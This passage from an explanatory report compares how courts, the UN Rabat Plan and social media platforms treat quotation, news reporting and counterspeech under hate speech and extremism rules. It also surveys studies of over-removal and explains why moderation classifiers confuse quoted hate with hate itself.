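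The court accepted that onlookers could infer from the circumstances that he was using the rune to criticise Söder by exaggeration. But this inference was not immediately obvious, and he had not crossed out or broken the rune. The court did set aside the sentence, partly because the lower court should have considered discharging him for minor guilt. He had put the sign away as soon as the police spoke to him, and the officer in charge of policing the demonstration had not initially known that the single rune was illegal.

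Another dispute concerns the writer Norbert Bolz. In January 2024 the left-wing newspaper taz posted an item about opposition to the right-wing party AfD with a line meaning "Germany awakens". Bolz replied that a good translation of "woke" was "Germany, awake!", a Nazi slogan. The two phrases differ by one letter in German, according to The European Conservative's *German Scholar's Home Raided Over Ironic Tweet*. In October 2025 police searched his home over the reply. Brussels Signal's *Berlin police raid prominent writer's home over old post mocking wokeness* (2025) reports that his defenders say he was mocking the newspaper's wording.

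In *Nazi stuff sacred*, the writers' association PEN Berlin complains that four state agencies failed to recognise Bolz's irony. It also defends a man whom prosecutors accused of using a banned symbol because he asked a question that ended "or 'Generation Germany Awake'?" Searches and accusations require only suspicion, so neither case shows that repeating the slogan in this way is a crime.

Bolz's reply looks like approval of a Nazi slogan when read alone, but like a joke about a headline when read under the newspaper's post. The judges in Nix's case ignored his other posts because readers of the third post could not see that it belonged to a series. That reasoning would help Bolz, because his reply was attached to the post it mocked. The Bavarian court's reasoning would count against him, since readers still have to compare the two phrases to get the joke.

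### The six factors of the Rabat Plan

The United Nations human rights office, OHCHR, held expert workshops in 2011 and 2012 on where to draw the line between offensive speech and criminal incitement. The experts agreed their recommendations in Rabat, Morocco, in 2012, and OHCHR published them as the *Rabat Plan of Action* (2013). The plan interprets Article 20 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that requires states to prohibit advocacy of hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. Guidance from the United Nations lists six factors:

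- the social and political context
- the speaker, including their position
- the speaker's intent
- the content and form of the speech
- its extent and magnitude, such as how many people it reaches
- the likelihood that it will incite action against the target group, and how soon.

Under the Rabat test, a statement should be a crime only if it meets all six parts, according to a summary by OHCHR (2022). The intent part protects most reporters because it requires advocacy and incitement rather than "mere distribution or circulation", as Media Defence's *Module 6* explains. Jersild's broadcast reached a large audience; the Danish government said that most Danes normally watched the programme. But nobody thought he meant to incite hatred, so his broadcast would not have been a crime under the test.

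The plan is non-binding guidance for states. It sets a deliberately high threshold for criminal punishment, so a statement can fall short of it and still be hateful. Germany's symbol ban creates a different kind of offence, for which prosecutors need not prove that the accused supported Nazism or that the display was likely to cause harm.

### What evidence each test needs

The tests require different kinds of evidence, and only the German one can often be applied to an image or phrase on its own.

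| Test | Words or image alone | Surrounding material | Speaker | Audience or effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Jersild* | Not enough | The whole item, including its introduction | Role as a journalist, purpose and preparation | Well-informed viewers and the power of television |
| *Roj TV* | Not enough | Years of programmes | Funding and links to the PKK | A wide television audience |
| *Magyar Jeti* | Not enough | Whether the article endorses, repeats or only links | Knowledge, good faith and care | Not among the five questions |
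| BGH | Enough if the opposition is obvious | Helps if it makes the opposition obvious | Sincere opposition is not enough | What an observer would recognise immediately |
| Rabat Plan | Content and form are one factor | Social and political context | Position and intent | Reach and likelihood of action |

Courts also differ on how much surrounding material to consider. The Strasbourg judges considered Jersild's whole item, including an introduction spoken by someone else. The Danish courts examined extracts from four years of Roj TV's programmes. The German courts judged Nix by one post out of six, although the others contained better evidence of what he meant. The courts were asking what a reader of that post would understand, and the rest of the series mattered much less to that question.

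Judges who used the same evidence disagreed, mostly about whether a journalist's disapproval can be implied or has to be explicit. In the two Danish appeals and the Strasbourg judgment, 16 judges voted against Jersild and 14 for him, but he won because he had a majority in the last court. The European Commission of Human Rights, which at the time examined complaints before they reached the Court, had also sided with him, by 12 votes to 4.

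In Jersild and 444.hu, the European Court of Human Rights allowed journalists to quote others without formally stating disapproval, but in Nix it allowed Germany to convict people who display Nazi symbols unless their opposition is obvious.

German judges have disagreed about whether clearly opposing a banned symbol makes its use legal. In 1970 the BGH refused to make an exception for an artist who had painted swastikas on plastic piggy banks, but it changed its position in 1972 and cleared the piggy banks in 1974. In the punk seller's case, the regional court at first thought that most of his items were legal. A higher court in Stuttgart disagreed, holding that the ban covered even clearly critical uses, and sent the case to trial. The regional court then convicted him, holding that large-scale use was illegal however clear the criticism, but the BGH overturned the conviction.

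## How platforms wrote and applied the same exceptions

Social media companies have written purpose exceptions much like those in the statutes, but Meta and YouTube expect the user to make the permitted purpose clear. Judges spent years deciding whether Jersild's interview promoted racism. The companies have to decide the same question for enormous numbers of posts, often within minutes and without hearing from the person who posted.

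### From a war photograph to written exceptions

In 2016 the Norwegian writer Tom Egeland posted on Facebook "The Terror of War", Nick Ut's 1972 photograph of a naked nine-year-old girl, Phan Thi Kim Phuc, running from a napalm attack in Vietnam. Facebook removed it for nudity and suspended Egeland. It also removed copies posted by the newspaper Aftenposten and by Norway's prime minister, Erna Solberg. Aftenposten's editor protested in an open letter on the paper's front page, and on 9 September Facebook restored the picture because of its historical importance. The next month Facebook announced that it would allow more material that was newsworthy or important to the public interest, even if it broke the rules.

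This became the newsworthiness allowance, under which Meta, Facebook's parent company, leaves up a post that breaks a rule because the public interest outweighs the risk of harm. Only Meta's policy team can grant the allowance, and only after someone refers a case to it. The Oversight Board's *Posts Sharing Speeches in Syrian Conflict* (2025) reports that Meta granted it 68 times in the year to June 2022, 69 times the next year and 32 times the year after that. Ordinary news reporting therefore depends on the exceptions inside each rule, which any reviewer can apply.

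YouTube's exception covers material with an "educational, documentary, scientific, or artistic" purpose. A video containing hate speech may qualify if it condemns or refutes the speech, or includes opposing views. For extremist material, YouTube warns uploaders that an explanation in the title or description may not be enough, and that the context should be in the pictures or sound. The New York Times reported in June 2025 that YouTube had told reviewers to leave up public-interest videos if no more than half of the content broke its rules, up from a quarter.

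Meta's rule on hateful conduct makes an exception for people who repeat slurs or someone else's speech to condemn or report it, but Meta adds, "Where intention is unclear, we may remove content." Its policy on dangerous organisations and individuals bans glorifying, supporting or representing the people and groups on Meta's secret list, but users may still report on them, discuss them neutrally or condemn them. Meta is stricter about unclear intent under this policy, saying "we default to removing content".

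Most public evidence about how reviewers apply these exceptions comes from the Oversight Board, a body that Meta created and funds to hear appeals. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts but only has to respond to its recommendations. Because the Board chooses only a few of the many appeals it receives, its decisions are better evidence of how mistakes happen than of how often they happen.

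### Quoting Goebbels and quoting a boarding school's founder

In October 2020 an American user posted a quotation wrongly attributed to Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, which claimed that arguments should appeal to emotion and that truth does not matter. The user added no comment. According to the Oversight Board's *Nazi quote* (2021), Facebook presumed that anyone quoting a designated person supported that person unless the post itself showed otherwise, but it did not disclose this in its public rules. The user had meant to criticise Donald Trump's presidency, and friends' comments suggested that they understood this, but Facebook's reviewers looked only at the post.

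The Board ordered Facebook to restore the post after considering the comments, the content of the quotation, the user's location and the timing during an election campaign. But it accepted that a platform moderating content about dangerous organisations at scale may need to remove posts that give too little context. Facebook responded to the Board's call for clearer rules by publishing the presumption in a softened form. It at first wrote that it "may remove" posts with unclear intent, and in December 2021 Meta changed this to removal by default.

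Explaining a quotation did not always prevent a post's removal. In *Goebbels Quote Bundle* (2023), Meta admitted that it had wrongly removed four posts containing another line attributed to Goebbels, about repeating a lie until people believe it. All four included neutral, informative descriptions of Nazi propaganda.

The Oversight Board's *Wampum belt* concerns a quotation with much more context. In August 2021, an Indigenous North American artist posted a picture of a belt of woven shells, an artwork about the unmarked graves at a former residential school in Kamloops, Canada. The artwork's title, "Kill the Indian/ Save the Man", quotes the army officer who established the first federal boarding school for Native American children. The artist wrote that the work's "sole purpose is to bring awareness to this horrific story".

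No user reported the post. One of Meta's classifiers flagged it with low confidence as possible hate speech, and another predicted that it would reach many people, so the system sent it to a human reviewer. That reviewer removed it as hate speech, and a second reviewer rejected the artist's appeal. Meta restored the post after the Board selected the case, and argued that the artist's stated purpose should have been enough for a reviewer who knew nothing of the phrase's history. The Board held that the purpose would have been clear even without that statement, because the artist had put the title in quotation marks, told the story of Kamloops and identified with the victims.

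Meta wrote in its public rule at the time that it "may" remove hate speech quoted with unclear intent, but internally it instructed reviewers to err on the side of removal. Meta could not tell the Board how accurately reviewers recognised counterspeech. Reviewers marked each post as violating or non-violating without recording whether an exception applied, so Meta would have had to assemble a test sample by hand to measure their accuracy.

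The Forward describes a similar mistake on Instagram. A user shared an antisemitic interview with the rapper Ye alongside a reporter's video condemning his remarks, and Meta removed the post as hate speech.

### An exception that Facebook lost for three years

In January 2021 an Instagram user in the United States posted a picture of Abdullah Öcalan, the imprisoned PKK leader, and called for discussion of his solitary confinement. The user did not mention the PKK, endorse violence or ask for Öcalan's release. A moderator removed the post as support for a dangerous individual, and a second moderator agreed.

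In 2017, partly because of international concern about Öcalan's treatment, Facebook wrote guidance that made an exception for posts debating the conditions in which designated people were held. It failed to transfer the guidance when it moved to a new review system in 2018, and discovered the mistake only while preparing its explanation for the Oversight Board's *Öcalan's isolation* case. The company said it was "not technically feasible" to count the posts removed in the meantime.

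The guidance had always been internal, so users whose posts it protected could not point out that reviewers were ignoring it. Meta also trains its automated classifiers on reviewers' decisions, and the Board worried that the wrongful removals might have trained them to flag similar posts. It advised Facebook to remove those errors from its training data where necessary and add correctly labelled examples.

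### A newspaper's report on the Taliban

In January 2022 an Urdu-language newspaper in Hyderabad, India, reported on Facebook that a Taliban spokesman had promised to reopen schools and colleges for women and girls. The post had about 300 views. Another user began to report it but abandoned the form, which still triggered a classifier that sent the post for review. An Urdu-speaking reviewer removed it for praising the Taliban, and a second upheld the removal on appeal. Meta also penalized the newspaper's page and restricted its administrator's account.

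The post then entered High Impact False Positive Override, a queue for correcting mistaken removals. Software ranks the posts in the queue by factors such as sensitivity, likely reach and the chance of an error, and reviewers check as many as they can. Meta had fewer than 50 Urdu reviewers for this work, who also had other duties, and none of them got to the newspaper's post. Meta reversed the removal only after the Oversight Board took up the case.

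Meta could not explain why both reviewers had made the same mistake. The Oversight Board's *Mention of the Taliban in news reporting* (2022) suggests that their instructions were part of the cause. Reviewers had to remove content as praise if it "makes people think more positively about" a designated group, and news of a group's promise to educate girls arguably does that. Meta told the Board that reporting could include positive statements, but its internal guidance for reviewers did not include this allowance or a definition of "reporting on".

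The Board also objected to removing posts by default whenever users failed to state their intent, because it thought this could lead reviewers to remove obvious journalism. Later cases involved posts that were hard to mistake for praise. In August 2023 a Dutch cartoonist drew Taliban men lowering a car crusher onto women, with a dial labelled "oppress-o-meter" and a caption that included the word "oppression". Meta removed the cartoon under the same policy and restored it after the Board intervened, according to the Oversight Board's *Cartoon Showing Taliban Oppression Against Women*.

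### "Shaheed", a word with no exceptions

Until 2024 Meta removed every post it found that called a designated person "shaheed", an Arabic honorific often translated as "martyr". The exceptions for reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation did not apply. The rule worked much like a blocklist, except that the post also had to refer to a designated person. Meta believed the word probably caused more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms.

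In February 2023, after failing to agree internally on a better rule, Meta asked the Oversight Board for advice. *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”*, the Board's reply, lists the kinds of post that the ban would catch, including a government's announcement of a death, a human rights defender's account of a summary execution, and a resident's complaint about the state of a road named after a designated person. "Shaheed" can also describe someone who dies in an accident or as a victim of terrorism, and some people have it as a name.

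The Board recommended removing such posts only if they broke another rule or contained one of three signs of violence: a picture of a weapon, a stated intention or call to use or carry one, or a reference to an attack that was on Meta's list. Even then, the exceptions would apply. After Hamas's attack on Israel in October 2023, the Board commissioned a study of more than 12,000 public posts containing the word and found only two that supported Hamas. The researchers could not see posts that Meta had already removed, so the study does not show how supporters of Hamas used the word before moderation.

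CyberWell's *Shaheed* (2024) warned that a looser rule could spread material promoting terrorism, and urged Meta to put more resources into enforcing its other rules. Meta nevertheless agreed to the change in full. Meta's *Expanding Free Expression Across Cultural and Civic Discourse* (2025) reports the Board's finding that the daily number of posts containing "shaheed" that had more than 50,000 views rose by 19.5% after the change. The figure does not show how many of those posts Meta would previously have removed, or how many praised violence.

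### The changes of January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would remove less content. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, estimated that one or two of every ten enforcement actions in December 2024 might have been mistakes. Meta narrowed its hate speech policy, renamed it "Hateful Conduct", and began to allow some attacks it had banned, such as calling gay or transgender people mentally ill. It kept the exception for quoting hateful speech to condemn it or report on it.

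Meta also stopped scanning for less serious violations, which it now usually reviews only after a user complains. It still scans automatically for what it considers serious harms, including terrorism. It began to require more confidence before removing posts, and to use language models as a second check on some of them. The Oversight Board complained in April 2025 that Meta had made the changes hastily and had not published any prior assessment of their effect on human rights.

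Meta reported that its enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by about half from the previous quarter to the first quarter of 2025. In the first quarter, it acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content on Facebook, the fewest since 2018. Its estimate of the share of Facebook views that included bullying and harassment rose slightly, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%. For the third quarter, Meta reported that the precision of its removals was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram.

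These figures cover all kinds of removal, so wrongly removing a news report that quotes a militant counts the same as wrongly removing an advertisement. A platform can make fewer mistakes by getting better at recognising quotation or by removing less. Most of the changes Meta announced were ways of removing less, and its figures cannot show whether reviewers got better at applying the exceptions.

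### Decisions from 2025 and 2026

Meta continued to remove journalism under its policy on dangerous organisations. In May 2025 a verified journalist posted his own report about a 2012 conference on Somalia, which the British broadcaster Channel 4 had aired in 2013. In it, he showed leaders and flags of the armed group al-Shabaab and asked why the conference had excluded the group. Meta removed the video, then agreed that it was a news report with "appropriate editorial intervention". The Oversight Board called such errors "all too frequent" in *Journalistic Video on Somalia’s Future*.

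Meta's *Press Release By The Oromo Liberation Front* (2026) acknowledges another mistake, the removal of two users' posts under the dangerous organisations policy. Both posts shared an Ethiopian political party's announcement that it had got its head office back. The Oversight Board also describes Meta's removal of a Facebook reply linking to a Wikipedia article about Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the Islamist group that led the overthrow of Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad. Meta restored all three posts after the Board raised them.

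The Board split over two posts from the last days of Assad's rule that relayed speeches by HTS leaders. In November 2024 a self-described journalist posted a video in which a commander told fighters to "attack your enemies and suffocate them" and told government soldiers to flee, defect or die. The caption named the speaker and included hashtags about the offensive. In December another user posted a picture of the group's leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa, with an extract from a speech and no caption. Meta removed both posts within 15 minutes.

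Meta argued that the first post was not news reporting because the user had shared HTS's own video in full, without editorial intervention. Nothing in the second post showed why the user had shared it. The Oversight Board agreed that both posts broke the rules on dangerous organisations and on incitement. A majority still ordered Meta to restore them under the newsworthiness allowance, because Syrians needed information about a fast-moving war and the posts were unlikely to cause further harm. A minority thought the posts relayed orders to kill, with no commentary and little information to help civilians stay safe.

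The case also showed that Meta still had other unpublished exceptions four years after the Öcalan decision, so users could not tell which exceptions protected them. Meta's public policy gave news reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation as examples of permitted discourse, but its internal list had twelve categories, including satire, elections and disaster relief. In February 2025, after al-Sharaa became interim president, Meta secretly began allowing users to share his official communications. That rule became public only when the Board announced the case.

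### How Meta answered the recommendations

Meta publishes a response to each set of recommendations. Examples include *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post from a News Outlet* (2022), on the Taliban case; *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)*; and *Posts Sharing Speeches in Syrian Conflict* (2025). Engadget's *Facebook restores policy it 'lost' three years ago* covers Meta's response on Öcalan. The main recommendations about exceptions had the following outcomes.

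| Case | Recommendation | Meta's response |
|---|---|---|
| Goebbels | Define "praise" and "support" | Published definitions in June 2021 |
| Goebbels | Publish the list of designated people and groups, or examples | Still kept the list secret in October 2025 |
| Öcalan | Restore the lost guidance | Restored it |
| Wampum belt, Taliban | Test how accurately reviewers apply exceptions | Reported in 2023 that it was tracking this for dangerous organisations, but did not share results |
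| Taliban | Narrow the definition of "praise" | Replaced the ban on praise in December 2023 with bans on "glorification" and "unclear references" |
| Taliban | Clarify the exception for reporting | Added public definitions and examples in August 2023 |
| Taliban | Improve the correction queue and add reviewers | Ran experiments and promised to pool reviewers |
| "Shaheed" | End the blanket ban and apply the exceptions | Agreed in full in July 2024 |
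| "Shaheed" | Publish accuracy results by language or region | Declined |
| Syria | Allow more sharing of armed groups' statements in a crisis | Began assessing whether this was feasible |
| Syria | Study how the ban on relaying such statements affects civilians | Consulted outside experts, but planned no formal research |

Meta has rewritten its rules more readily than it has published evidence of how well reviewers apply them. In a decision on news reports about the Proud Boys, an American far-right group, the Oversight Board (2024) complained that it could not verify some of the improvements Meta had reported after the Taliban case. The new wording also had drawbacks, because it made the old default a separate offence by banning "unclear references", and Meta at first gave no examples of what would break the ban.

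### The argument over removing by default

Meta's main argument for removing unclear posts is consistency. The company told the Board in the Taliban case that it prefers reviewers not to infer intent, because this reduces "subjectivity, bias, and inequitable enforcement" and keeps the policy workable at scale. Reviewers in different countries are more likely to agree on whether a caption condemns a group than on what its author meant. A post can also spread while reviewers deliberate. The HTS commander's video reached almost 5,000 views in under 15 minutes.

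Meta also fears that if quoting a banned group without comment qualified as reporting, the group could have supporters distribute its propaganda as news. The Board accepts that this risk is real and that armed groups may use outlets posing as independent media. But requiring a stated purpose does little to stop people acting in bad faith, who can learn which caption to write. The requirement is harder on honest users who don't know about it. Meta recognised part of this problem when it told reviewers, in its hate speech guidance, that a clear statement of intent would not always be sufficient.

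The Oversight Board replied that impartial journalists often avoid the open condemnation that reviewers look for. Removing content by default encourages them to censor themselves or add opinions to news reports. The European Court of Human Rights had a similar concern when it refused to require journalists to distance themselves formally from every quotation. In its opinion on "shaheed", the Board added that people living under an armed group may have to write about it respectfully for their own safety. It accepted that simple rules are sometimes appropriate at scale, but found that this rule especially burdened Arabic speakers and Muslims.

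The default explains only some of the mistakes. It accounts for the removal of the first Goebbels quotation and al-Sharaa's speech, which users posted without any explanation. But the wampum artist, the Dutch cartoonist and the journalist reporting on Somalia all gave plenty of context, and their posts qualified under Meta's existing exceptions. Changing the default would have helped them only if reviewers and classifiers had also become better at recognising that context.

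Meta tested one narrower rule before adopting it. It had doubted whether reviewers could reliably tell, for example, when a post calling an armed man "shaheed" was neutral discussion. It applied the Board's proposal to a sample of real posts from countries where the word is common. Meta reported in July 2024 that initial results indicated the three signs of violence, together with its other rules, caught "the most potentially harmful content" without restricting speech disproportionately. It did not publish the sample size or error rates, so outsiders cannot tell how much harmful speech the narrower rule missed.

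## What platforms removed by mistake

Platforms publish little about how accurately they apply their exceptions, so outsiders have tried to measure over-removal, the removal of material that the applicable rule permits. Archivists have counted videos that disappeared, researchers have surveyed users, lawyers have read deleted comments, and appeal bodies have reviewed contested decisions. These groups disagree about what counts as a mistake, and some of the best-known figures don't measure mistakes.

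### War footage on YouTube

The Syrian Archive, now a project of the nonprofit Mnemonic, has saved copies of online footage of the Syrian war since 2014. In June 2017 YouTube began using machine learning to look for objectionable videos. The New Arab reported that by September the archive's co-founder, Hadi al-Khatib, had reviewed about 900 groups and individuals and found that some 180 channels connected with Syria had closed since June. YouTube restored about 20 of these channels, with some 400,000 videos, and was still considering another 150,000. According to ITPro's *YouTube wrongly removes Syria conflict videos*, YouTube conceded that "sometimes we make the wrong call". The Benton Institute's *Erasing History* gives a much higher figure of some 900 channels gone within days, which may come from confusing the channels that closed with the groups al-Khatib reviewed.

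The restorations are the strongest evidence of error because YouTube reversed its own decisions. Rudaw reported that by March 2021 the archive had helped restore more than 650,000 videos. Restoring one channel can bring back thousands of videos, so YouTube may have made fewer than 650,000 separate mistakes.

Other widely quoted figures count everything that disappeared. Human Rights Watch's *Video Unavailable* (2020) reports that by June 2020, 361,061 of the 1,748,358 YouTube videos in the Syrian Archive (21%) were no longer online. For Mnemonic's Yemeni Archive, the share was 14% of 444,199 videos. Human Rights Watch also checked 5,396 posts and videos that its reports had linked to as evidence of abuse since 2007, and found that 619 (11%) were gone.

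The error messages rarely explained why a video was missing, and some uploaders had deleted their own material. In 2015 the American-led coalition against Islamic State posted a video of an airstrike on what it called a car-bomb factory near Mosul. The strike had hit the homes of Bassim Razzo and his brother, killing four members of Razzo's family. The coalition took the video down in 2016, after a journalist asked about it. A count of missing videos would include that deletion along with YouTube's mistaken removals.

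Even when a platform did remove the footage, it may have applied its rules correctly. The International Criminal Court based its arrest warrants for the Libyan commander Mahmoud al-Werfalli largely on seven videos of killings, some of which his own unit had posted. Such a video can be both propaganda and evidence. Human Rights Watch accepts that companies should promptly remove material that could incite violence. Its main objection is that they don't preserve it for investigators.

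The counts also miss anything removed before an archive saved it. In the first quarter of 2020, YouTube removed 6.1 million videos of all kinds. Automated systems flagged 93% of them, and YouTube took down about half of those before any user had watched them.

### Drug safety advice

Harm reduction means making drug use less dangerous without requiring people to stop, for example by testing pills or warning about doses. In *Problematizing content moderation by social media platforms*, Gomes and Sultan (2024) argue that companies mistake this advice for the promotion of drugs. In 2018 Facebook deleted Sesh Safety, a 50,000-member group that mainly shared safety advice and whose moderators removed any buying or selling. When the British charity Release added "drugs" to the title of its Instagram account, Instagram stopped recommending the account and flagged three older posts. Gomes and Sultan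 think the word triggered an automatic review.

Their article gives examples of such removals but does not estimate how often they happen, and at least one of its authors is affiliated with Release. Some of the removals may have followed the platforms' rules. According to the article, Meta banned posts in which people admitted to using drugs without mentioning help to stop, and TikTok banned showing or using drugs. Advice for people who intend to take a drug anyway could easily break rules like these. If it does, more accurate reviewers would remove more of it, and only a new exception would protect it.

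### Whose posts disappear

In *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences* (2021), Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues asked 909 Americans whether a social media site had taken down their content in the past year "for reasons you disagreed with". Overall, 29% said yes. So did 46% of transgender respondents, compared with 26% of cisgender respondents, and 34% of conservatives, compared with 25% of moderates. Black and white respondents did not differ significantly in how often they lost content, but 16% of Black respondents had lost an account, compared with 10% of white respondents. The researchers recruited extra people from several groups, so the 29% is not a national estimate.

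A user's disagreement with a removal is weak evidence that it was a mistake, because someone who posted real hate speech may disagree too. The researchers therefore analysed detailed answers from 207 conservative, transgender or Black users and compared the posts they described with the platforms' rules. Eleven of the 100 Black participants had posts about racism or racial justice removed, compared with two of the other 107. One participant had written about atrocities committed by white supremacists. Another reported that Facebook had classed a post about George Floyd's murder as hate speech and removed it.

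Conservatives more often described losing misinformation, hate speech or adult content, and the researchers judged that most of this broke the rules. The three groups had similar complaints, but on this analysis the kinds of removal mostly differed. The researchers, who describe themselves as politically liberal, could not see the posts and relied on participants' descriptions.

Some cases were hard to judge even if the participant's account was accurate. Facebook removed a post reading "Men are trash" that a transgender user had written about their own sexual assault. The researchers classed criticism of dominant groups as a grey area. A rule that protects men and women equally would prohibit those words unless it had an exception for people describing abuse.

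### Legal comments that vanished

For *Preventing “Torrents of Hate” or Stifling Free Expression Online?* (2024), the think tank The Future of Free Speech asked legal experts whether deleted comments were illegal. Researchers monitored 60 large Facebook pages and YouTube channels belonging to news media, politicians and parties in France, Germany and Sweden. In each country, they checked for missing comments every eight to ten minutes over two weeks in June and July 2023. Of the 1,276,731 comments they collected, 43,497 (3.4%) disappeared.

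The experts read 1,000 deleted comments from each platform in France and Germany, and all 1,624 from Sweden. They found most comments legal in every sample, from 87.5% on French YouTube channels to 99.7% on German Facebook pages.

This does not show that the platforms made mistakes, because their rules ban much that the law allows. Nearly 30% of the comments deleted from the Swedish Facebook pages were spam, including advertisements for love spells. Another legal comment called Indians "a bunch of insects", which a reviewer could reasonably remove as hate speech. To show that a platform had broken its own rules, the experts would have had to compare each comment with those rules as well as the criminal law.

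The researchers also could not tell who had deleted a comment. The platform may have removed it, or the owner of the page, or its author after noticing a typing error. This weakens their most striking result, that between 56% and 83% of the deleted comments were ordinary opinions that attacked no one.

The Future of Free Speech suggests that the German figures may reflect the Network Enforcement Act of 2017, under which large platforms risked heavy fines for systematically failing to remove illegal content. However, the law applied to both YouTube and Facebook, and the explanation fits only YouTube well. On German YouTube, 11.5% of comments disappeared, the highest rate in the study. On German Facebook, only 0.6% did, about half the French Facebook rate.

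The think tank also suggests that removing legal comments may be a bigger problem than leaving illegal ones up. Its experts read only deleted comments, so they did not count the illegal ones that stayed up. If the sample is representative, about 41,000 of the 43,497 deleted comments were legal. A similar number of illegal comments would have stayed up if roughly 3.3% of the surviving comments were illegal.

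The study also had no category for quotation or counterspeech. When a deleted comment was a reply, the people classifying it could see the original post or video but not the comment it answered. They could easily have mistaken a sarcastic repetition of someone's insult for the insult itself.

### Decisions overturned in the European Union

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, lets users complain to the platform about a moderation decision and then take the dispute to an independent body. Platforms reversed about 30% of the 165 million decisions that users contested internally, according to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*. Independent bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases over the same period and overturned 52% of those they resolved.

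By September 2026 the EU had eleven out-of-court dispute bodies. All are free for users, and the platform pays whether it wins or loses. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) argues that the fees now reward the number of cases a body handles rather than the quality of its decisions.

One of the bodies, Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, has published three reports whose periods overlap. It accepts complaints about content that platforms left up, as well as about removed content and suspended accounts (*Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026*, 2026).

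| Period | Share of decisions overturned | Cases included |
|---|---:|---|
| November 2024 to August 2025 | More than 75% | All decisions, including those where the platform sent no content |
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 59% | Only those where the Centre could review the content |
| October 2025 to September 2026 | About 75% | Only those where the Centre could review the content |

The first figure includes default rulings, which the Centre made in the user's favour when a platform failed to send the disputed post, according to TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe's First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*. The platform's original decision in these cases may still have been right. The problem continued in the second period, when the Centre issued more than 10,000 decisions but could review the content in fewer than 3,000 of them, according to the Irish broadcaster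 RTÉ.

All three figures also combine wrongful removals with failures to remove. According to Euronews (2026), in the year to March 2026 the Centre reviewed 1,400 decisions to leave up posts that users had reported as hate speech, and overturned 70% of them, or about 980. Glismann (2026), in *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren*, puts the total number of decisions that the Centre found wrong at just over 1,700. More than half of the mistakes were therefore failures to remove hateful posts.

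Scams had a similar effect on Appeals Centre Europe's latest report, introduced in *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026). Fraud was the largest category of eligible disputes. EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026) reports that the Centre found rule violations in 86% of more than 1,000 cases where platforms had left reported scams online. The overturn rate may have risen from 59% to about 75% partly because the Centre received more of these complaints.

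Appeals Centre Europe does find wrongful removals. Its first report gives the example of a post about self-examination for cancer that a platform had removed for nudity. The Centre also reported overturning about two-thirds of the decisions it reviewed on restricted goods and services. On Meta's platforms that category includes weapons and alcohol as well as drugs, so the figure is not enough to confirm what Gomes and Sultan say about safety advice.

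### Who appeals

Even an overturn rate for removals alone would not measure the share of all removals that were wrong, because appeal bodies review only contested decisions. People are more likely to contest a decision they believe is mistaken.

Suppose that a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly, and users appeal 40 of the wrongful removals and 40 of the correct ones. An appeals body that never errs would overturn 40 of the 80 decisions. This overturn rate of 50% exaggerates the platform's error rate, which is 10%. The number of successful appeals understates how many mistakes the platform made, because nobody appealed the other 60.

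Facebook's figures for the first quarter of 2020, which Human Rights Watch compiled, show how much appeals can miss.

| Category | Removed | Appealed | Restored on appeal | Restored without appeal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Terrorist propaganda | 6.3 million | 180,100 | 22,900 | 199,200 |
| Graphic violence | 25.5 million | 479,700 | 119,500 | 1,500 |
| Hate speech | 9.6 million | 1.3 million | 63,600 | 1,100 |
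| Organised hate | 4.7 million | 232,900 | 57,300 | 11,300 |

Users appealed about 14% of Facebook's hate speech removals but only 3% of its terrorist propaganda removals. About 90% of the content that Facebook restored after removing it as terrorist propaganda came back without an appeal, so a study of appeals alone would have missed most of the mistakes Facebook corrected in that category. Almost every hate speech restoration followed an appeal, which could mean either that Facebook made few other mistakes or that it had no good way of finding them.

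How easy it is to complain also affects which cases are brought. On 30 November 2026, the European Commission made Meta's commitments to simplify reporting and appeals binding, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). Meta has four months to let users reach the tool for reporting illegal content in two clicks instead of 11 to 20. If different people then complain, overturn rates could change even if Meta's reviewers are as accurate as before.

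### The totals nobody has

No study has measured the share of posts discussing harm that platforms remove. Researchers would need a random sample of everything people post, including posts that a platform blocks before anyone sees them. They would then have to identify the posts that discuss harm and check what happened to each one. Only the platforms have the necessary records, and when the Oversight Board examined the wampum belt case, Meta's reviewers were not even recording whether an exception applied.

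Researchers also rarely count missed harmful speech alongside wrongful removals, even though a platform can reduce wrongful removals just by removing less. In *Thigh gaps and filtered snaps*, an interview study about eating disorders, a specialist described a severely underweight TikTok user whose videos all showed her body. Commenters asked her for diet tips, but TikTok refused to remove the videos because she had never mentioned eating disorders.

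## How classifiers handle quotation and counterspeech

Meta's human reviewers sometimes removed posts whose captions plainly condemned the quoted material. Automated classifiers make the same mistake, and researchers can measure it more easily there by running thousands of test sentences through a classifier and comparing its labels with the correct ones.

### Why a classifier learns words before stance

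A classifier trained on comments that people have labelled gives weight to any feature that predicts the labels, whatever the reason. *Lost in Moderation* found that in HateXplain, a widely used set of labelled posts, 85% of the sentences containing neutral names for marginalised groups were labelled "hateful". A classifier that flagged all of these sentences based on the name alone would be right 85% of the time.

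Stance is harder to learn because it depends on how the parts of a sentence relate. In "Statements like 'immigrants are scum' are deeply hurtful", the last three words reverse the effect of the quotation. Writers can express disapproval in many other ways, and each is rare in the training data, so a classifier that ignores them all makes few extra mistakes in training.

The labels can also be misleading. Gligorić and colleagues point out that researchers often collect comments by searching for words that accompany harmful content, then ask annotators whether a text "contains" hateful or rude language. A comment that quotes an insult does contain it, so an annotator who answers literally will mark the comment as harmful, and the classifier will learn to do the same.

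### HateCheck's test of quoted hate

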